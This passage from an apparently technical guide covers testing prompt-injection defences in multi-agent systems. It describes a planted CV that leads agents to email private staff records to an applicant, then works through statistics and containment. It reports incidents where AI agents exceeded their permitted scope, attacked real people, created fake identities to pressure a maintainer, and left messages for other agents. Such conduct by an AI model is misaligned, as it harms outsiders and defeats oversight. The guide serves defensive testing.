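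The defence stopped only half of the withheld attacks that would otherwise have worked. The leak rate rose only from 2% to 4% because the withheld attacks were much weaker to begin with, and it could be far higher with stronger attacks from the same families.

The withheld set should include a live search as well as saved texts. Saved texts let a tester compare defences on equal terms, and a search shows what an attacker could find next. The search should be allowed to use the links between agents so that it can look for weaknesses like the delegation gap, which Peters-Gill and colleagues found but their fixed attacks rarely exploited.

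### Keeping the set private

A withheld set of attacks stays useful only while developers don't know what is in it, so someone else should hold it and run the tests. Even then, developers can learn a little about the set from every score they receive.

Suppose a private set has 100 attacks, and a developer submits 50 versions of a defence that all have a true ASR of 10%. Any one version has about a 2.4% chance of scoring 4% or lower by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the 50 does so is

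1 − (1 − 0.024)^50 ≈ 70%.

The developer could publish that version's score in good faith, even though the version is no better than the other 49. Limiting the number of submissions prevents most of this, as does a final run on attacks that no earlier version has faced.

Outsiders can't check whether the attacks in a private set are fair or whether the scoring is correct. To address this, the tester can replace the set on a fixed schedule and publish the old one with its transcripts. Other researchers can then find mistakes, and companies can use the old attacks to check their fixes. Support for this arrangement comes mainly from single-agent results and the general logic of testing, so the first multi-agent evaluation to use it should report scores on both the published and private sets. The gap between them would measure how much tuning had inflated the published score.

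## A worked test design with sample sizes

The office system is small enough to test completely. A useful evaluation would show whether a job applicant can obtain staff records through the agents, whether dividing the work among four agents makes that more likely, and how much a given defence helps.

### Attacker, forbidden effect and permissions

The attacker is an applicant with no login who submits one CV through the company's public form and sees nothing that happens afterward. The test checks whether staff records stay confidential. The forbidden effect is at least one private record reaching an email address the applicant chose. The company permits the CV to influence the manager's summary and the shared notes.

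| | Public documents | Private staff records | Company email | Shared notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Submits one CV | No | No | No direct access |
| Personnel manager | Read | Read | Send | Read |
| Reader agent | Read | No | No | Read and add |
| Records agent | No | Read while the manager is logged in | No | Read and add |
| Mail agent | No | No | Send | Read and add |
| Orchestrator | No | No | No | Read and add |
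| Single agent, for comparison | Read | Read while the manager is logged in | Send | Read and add |

Software outside the models enforces every "No" in the table. The tester first checks this by attacking the database from a receptionist's account and by running the reader agent alone on the planted CVs. If either attempt gets a private record, the table is wrong and the tester has to repair the system before running the main test.

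The defence in this example is a scope check. The manager chooses a task type from a menu, and each type has a fixed scope that specifies which records the agents may open and whether they may email outside addresses. Software checks every database query and outgoing email against that scope, which no agent can edit.

### Tasks and conditions

The tester writes 100 tasks, each with a different request from the manager and its own set of CVs. Sixty tasks, such as summarising the week's applications, need neither staff records nor outside email. The other 40 require sending staff data outside the company, for example salary details to the payroll firm. Without these 40, a defence that blocked all outside email would look perfect. Each task has its own attack text, and 30 of the texts come from attack families withheld from the defence's developers.

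Three systems run the same tasks:

| System | Set-up |
|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent has all the tools |
| Full system | Four agents have the permissions above |
| Summary link cut | The reader opens the planted CV, but the orchestrator receives a summary that the reader wrote from a clean copy |

Swapping in a clean summary lets the office keep working. The reader can still copy the planted request into the shared notes, so any remaining leaks must have come through the notes.

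Each system runs with and without the defence, which makes six conditions. In each one, every task runs once with the planted passage and once without it. The clean runs measure benign utility and show whether records leak without an attack. The total is

3 systems × 2 defence settings × 2 versions of the CV × 100 tasks = 1,200 runs.

All agents use the same model version, and the tester shuffles the order of the runs so that a change in the model provider's service can't affect just one condition. The log records every document an agent opens, every message and note, every tool call (including blocked calls) with its arguments, and every email that arrives. These records are enough to find the stage at which each attack stopped.

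### What zero leaks can show

Suppose a company attacks its defended office in 60 independent trials and nothing leaks. The true leak rate could still be well above zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing no leaks in 60 trials is (1 − p)^60. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result doesn't rule out at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%.

This is a one-sided bound, which suits a company that only wants to know how high the rate could be. A two-sided 95% interval has an upper limit of about 6%. Both are correct, but a report should state which it uses.

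A small rate can still be dangerous when an attacker can keep trying. With a 2% success rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

If each try has a 4.9% chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak in 100 tries is over 99%. To show with 95% confidence that this chance is below 10%, the tester would need about 2,840 independent trials without a leak. Few testers can run that many trials for every attack, so for rare but serious leaks it is better to rely on software that makes the leak impossible, and to test that software directly.

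The 87% also depends on every try having the same 2% chance. If 2% of tasks always leak and the rest never do, an applicant who repeats one attack on one kind of task will either succeed on the first try or never. The expected number of attempts per leak depends on the same assumption.

### Enough trials to compare two conditions

Comparing two leak rates usually takes more trials than finding a leak. For true rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, the number of trials needed in each condition is approximately

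n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For rates of 10% and 25%, the formula gives (1.053 + 0.443)² ÷ 0.0225, or about 100 trials per condition. Distinguishing 2% from 5% takes about 590 trials per condition.

The tester should also choose the main comparisons before the first run. In this design, they are the undefended full system against the undefended single agent, and the full system with and without the defence. In part of their *ORBIT* experiments, Hagag and colleagues examined whether colluding agents gained an advantage in 15 combinations of defence and topology. Three results had intervals that excluded zero, but the effects were in inconsistent directions, and the researchers drew no conclusion from them. With 15 independent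 comparisons and no real effects, the chance of at least one such false positive is 1 − 0.95^15, or 54%.

### Why repeats of one task are not independent

The formulas above assume independent trials. Ten runs of one task are not ten independent trials, because every run uses the same request, CVs and attack text.

Suppose a tester runs 10 tasks 10 times each. Two tasks leak every time and eight never do, so 20 of the 100 runs leak. Treating the runs as independent gives a 95% interval of about 13% to 29%. But the tester has sampled only 10 tasks, and two leaking tasks out of 10 give an interval of 6% to 51%.

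Most cases fall between these extremes. If each task has m repeats and the results of two repeats have correlation ρ, the effective number of trials is

total runs ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With ρ = 0.5, 100 runs give about as much information as 18 independent trials if they come from 10 tasks, 67 if they come from 50 tasks, and 100 if every run has its own task. New tasks are therefore usually a better use of money than repeats, provided the tasks differ substantially. If a hundred tasks share one attack text, for example, its wording could make all of them succeed or fail together.

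Safin and colleagues faced this problem when they ran their 60 tasks with three random seeds. Because runs with the same seed shared the same tasks, they calculated intervals from the three seed averages, not from 180 separate trials. This is more cautious, and with only three averages the intervals are very wide. But the intervals show how much the results vary when the same tasks run again, not how they would change with new tasks. In the injected-document attack without the Observer, the Validator approved none of the 24 unsafe tasks with any seed. The one-sided upper bound on its error rate would be 4.1% if the 72 trials were independent, and 11.7% if the extra seeds added no information.

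To calculate an interval over tasks, the tester averages the repeats of each task and treats each average as one observation. The tester can also use the bootstrap, in which a program draws 100 tasks at random from the 100 tested, allowing duplicates, and keeps all the repeats of each task it draws. The program recalculates the leak rate for each of 10,000 such draws, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of those rates.

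The bootstrap fails when nothing leaks, because every resample also contains zero leaks. In *ORBIT*, GPT-5.4 agents with the dual-model defence had a propagation depth of 0.00 in 100 runs, with a bootstrap interval of 0.00 to 0.00. For the attack success rate in the same runs, the Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, had an upper limit of 3.7%. A tester who observes no leaks should use a Wilson interval or the bound above, with the number of tasks as n.

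When testers run the same tasks under two conditions, they should subtract one result from the other for each task and calculate the interval from those differences. This removes the variation that comes from some tasks being easier to attack than others. Hagag and colleagues also use this method.

### When to use a model as judge

A program can score the main outcome. Every invented staff record contains values that appear nowhere else, and each planted CV names its own email address. If one of those values arrives at that address, the attack succeeded. An agent might rewrite or encode a record in a way the program misses, so a person should also read every email sent to an unauthorised address. There should be few enough for this to be practical.

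Some questions need a judge because a program can't easily tell whether the reader's summary paraphrases the planted request, or whether a summary for the manager is good enough to count as a completed task. A language model can judge these, but the tester has to measure its errors.

*ORBIT* reports three checks of its judge:

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The judge scores the same decisions again | 95.4% |
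| A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, scores them | 92.5% |
| One human grader scores 100 samples | 91% |

The first two comparisons cover about 1,300 decisions. The 95.4% agreement shows that the judge is consistent, but a consistent judge can still be wrong, and two models can make the same mistakes. The human comparison is the most informative, but 91 agreements in 100 samples give a confidence interval of roughly 84% to 95%, and using only one grader leaves it unknown how often two people would have disagreed.

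In one of *ORBIT*'s comparisons of web-browsing defences, GPT-4o judged the undefended runs and GPT-4.1 judged the defended ones. A difference in strictness between the judges could therefore look like an effect of the defence. That difference probably can't explain the largest drop, from 36% to between 7% and 10%, but it makes differences of a few percentage points hard to interpret. The same judge should score every condition, and its input should not reveal which condition a run came from.

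Judge errors matter most when leaks are rare. Suppose a judge finds every real leak but also mistakes 5% of harmless runs for leaks. A true leak rate of 25% then appears as 28.8%, and a true rate of 3% appears as 7.9%. A defence that cut the true rate from 25% to 3% would prevent 88% of leaks but appear to prevent only 73%. The tester should therefore have two people independently label a sample, and report the judge's missed leaks and false alarms separately. AISI has published a statistical framework for assessing model judges, and another, HiBayES, for evaluations with data at several levels, such as repeated runs within tasks.

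### A filled-in results table

The numbers in this table are invented. Each row covers 100 tasks, with one attacked run and one clean run per task. A forbidden call is an attempt to open records outside the task's scope or to email the address the applicant chose.

| System | Defence | Attacked runs with a forbidden call | Attacked runs with a leak (95% interval) | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
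| Single agent | Off | 11 | 10 (5.5–17.4%) | 93 |
| Single agent | On | 12 | 1 (0.2–5.4%) | 85 |
| Full system | Off | 27 | 25 (17.5–34.3%) | 90 |
| Full system | On | 26 | 3 (1.0–8.5%) | 81 |
| Summary link cut | Off | 4 | 4 (1.6–9.8%) | 89 |
| Summary link cut | On | 5 | 0 (0–3.7%) | 80 |

No clean run leaked.

With a single agent and the defence off, the applicant obtained records in 10 runs that the permission table forbids applicants to have. No authority passed between agents, because one agent held all of it. The agent completed 93 clean tasks, close to the full system's 90, so comparing the two is reasonably fair.

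With the defence on, the single agent's leaks fell from 10 to one. The defended full system leaked in three runs, but a difference of two runs is too small to show which defended system is safer.

With the defence off, the full system leaked on 25 tasks. All 25 leaks are escalations between agents, since the reader can neither open the records nor send email. Nineteen tasks leaked only in the full system, four only with the single agent, and six in both. The full system's leak rate was therefore 15 percentage points higher, with a paired interval of 6 to 24. Dividing the work made this attack more likely to succeed with this model. Another model or set of roles might reverse the result, so it doesn't show that teams are less safe in general.

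Turning the defence on in the full system cut leaks by 22 percentage points, with an interval of 13 to 31 if two tasks leaked in both conditions. The number of runs with a forbidden call hardly changed, so the agents were about as easy to persuade as before, and the drop in leaks came from the software. It still let a leak through in three of the 26 runs with a forbidden call (12%, with an interval of 4% to 29%).

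Suppose the log shows that all three leaks occurred in tasks that send staff data outside the company. The tasks' scope allowed outside email but didn't name a recipient, so the company can fix this by adding one. Until then, 100 independent attempts at a 3% leak rate would have a 95% chance of causing at least one leak. Running those three tasks ten more times each would show whether they leak every time or only occasionally. The tester shouldn't include these runs in the leak rate, because the tasks were chosen for having leaked.

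The defence also reduced the number of completed clean tasks from 90 to 81. If all nine lost completions were among the 40 tasks that share staff data, completions in that group fell from 36 to 27, so the defence stopped a quarter of the legitimate sharing that used to work. The overall drop of 10% would then understate the effect on the people who do that work.

With the summary link cut and the defence off, leaks fell from 25 to four, so most depended on the reader's summary. The other four must have used the shared notes, and the log should show the planted request there. Each applicant's address appears only in that applicant's CV, so even four leaks are unlikely to be accidents. The comparison doesn't show why the summary worked. The orchestrator may have trusted the reader, or the reader may have made the request sound more routine.

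With the summary link cut and the defence on, none of the 100 runs leaked. This is weak evidence that the defence works, because only five runs contained a forbidden call for the scope check to block. Zero failures in five is compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

Other results could overturn the main conclusions:

| Conclusion | Result that would overturn it |
|---|---|
| Authority crosses between agents | The reader alone obtains the records in the preliminary check |
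| Dividing the work makes leaks more likely | The single agent leaks as often as the full system on 100 new tasks |
| The defence prevents most leaks | An adaptive attacker gets records out in 20 of 100 new tasks with the defence on |

### Containing the test

A test of this kind gives capable agents tools and exposes them to attacks, so it could harm people outside the test. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking exercise on a simulated network 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5, which attacked a real software project, took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. One agent created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who still refused the malicious code. AISI found no resulting harm.

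The agents reached the internet without breaking out of their isolated machines, because AISI had given them open access so that they could download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents' actions weren't monitored in real time, but general security monitoring detected data leaving through the anonymity network Tor, and staff stopped every run within an hour. Open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests then but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

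In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. In its technical study, Järviniemi and colleagues resumed Mythos 5's attack in a simulation, after editing the model's summary of its earlier work to include 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real person outside the test. They then added a section telling the model not to attack, but it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Developers would normally put such a limit in the system prompt or the user's request, which might work better, but a 12% failure rate is far too high for an instruction to be the only barrier.

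Testers also have to check that the isolation works. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of runs that included one of the incidents.

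The office needs no internet access at all, which makes it easier to contain than a hacking exercise. The tester can take these precautions:

- Use only invented staff, records and passwords.
- Run a mail server that accepts any address but delivers only to mailboxes inside the test network.
- Block all other outgoing connections from the agents' tools, and try to reach an outside address from inside before each batch of runs.
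- Monitor tool calls as they happen, and stop a run automatically if an agent tries to leave the network.
- Restore a clean copy of the office before every run, and keep simultaneous runs apart.

The last precaution also helps keep the runs statistically independent. In AISI's incident, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them, so those runs were no longer independent. A program that writes adaptive attacks needs the same containment and should only be able to submit CVs.

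The tester should also confirm that every legitimate task has a permitted solution. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. This may have encouraged the misconduct, though agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. The developers' ordinary safeguards should stay on in the office test, because a company would have them on.

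AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. It resumed most of its testing about two months later, after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reassessing how it designs tests (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

### What to cut when money is short

If a run costs $2, the 1,200 runs cost $2,400, not counting the adaptive search or the time people spend writing tasks and checking labels. Testing a second model doubles the number of runs, and testing each model in three topologies triples that to 7,200. Hagag and colleagues ran about 90 conditions and still covered only a small part of what *ORBIT* can configure.

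Dropping whole conditions is better than reducing the number of tasks in all of them. With 50 tasks per condition instead of 100, the chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 25% falls from 80% to about 50%.

| Order of cuts | Condition | Runs saved | What the tester can no longer show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summary link cut, defence on | 200 | Very little, since few attacks get that far |
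| 2 | Single agent, defence on | 200 | Which defended design is safer |
| 3 | Summary link cut, defence off | 200 | Which route the attack depends on, except from logs |
| 4 | Single agent, defence off | 200 | Whether dividing the work adds to the danger |

The remaining 400 runs compare the full system with and without the defence, on attacked and clean tasks. They are enough for a company to decide whether to switch the defence on. A researcher who wants to claim that the interaction between agents caused the problem should make only the first three cuts.

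The tester needs clean runs of the full system to measure how much the defence reduces the completion of harmless tasks. Modest samples can leave the size of this reduction unclear. In *ORBIT*, GPT-5.4 agents completed 90.5% of harmless web tasks without a defence and 80.8% with the dual-model design. With at most 52 such tasks per condition, the intervals were 78% to 96% and 68% to 89%, so the defence might have reduced completion a lot or not at all. Detecting a drop from 90% to 80% takes about 200 tasks per condition if each condition uses a separate set of tasks. Running the same tasks in both conditions can reduce that number considerably.

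Stopping early can save money too. AISI's open-source tool, optstop, keeps running tests where the results are uncertain and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. The tester has to set the stopping rule in advance, because someone who checks the results after every ten runs and stops as soon as the defence looks effective will too often approve an ineffective one.
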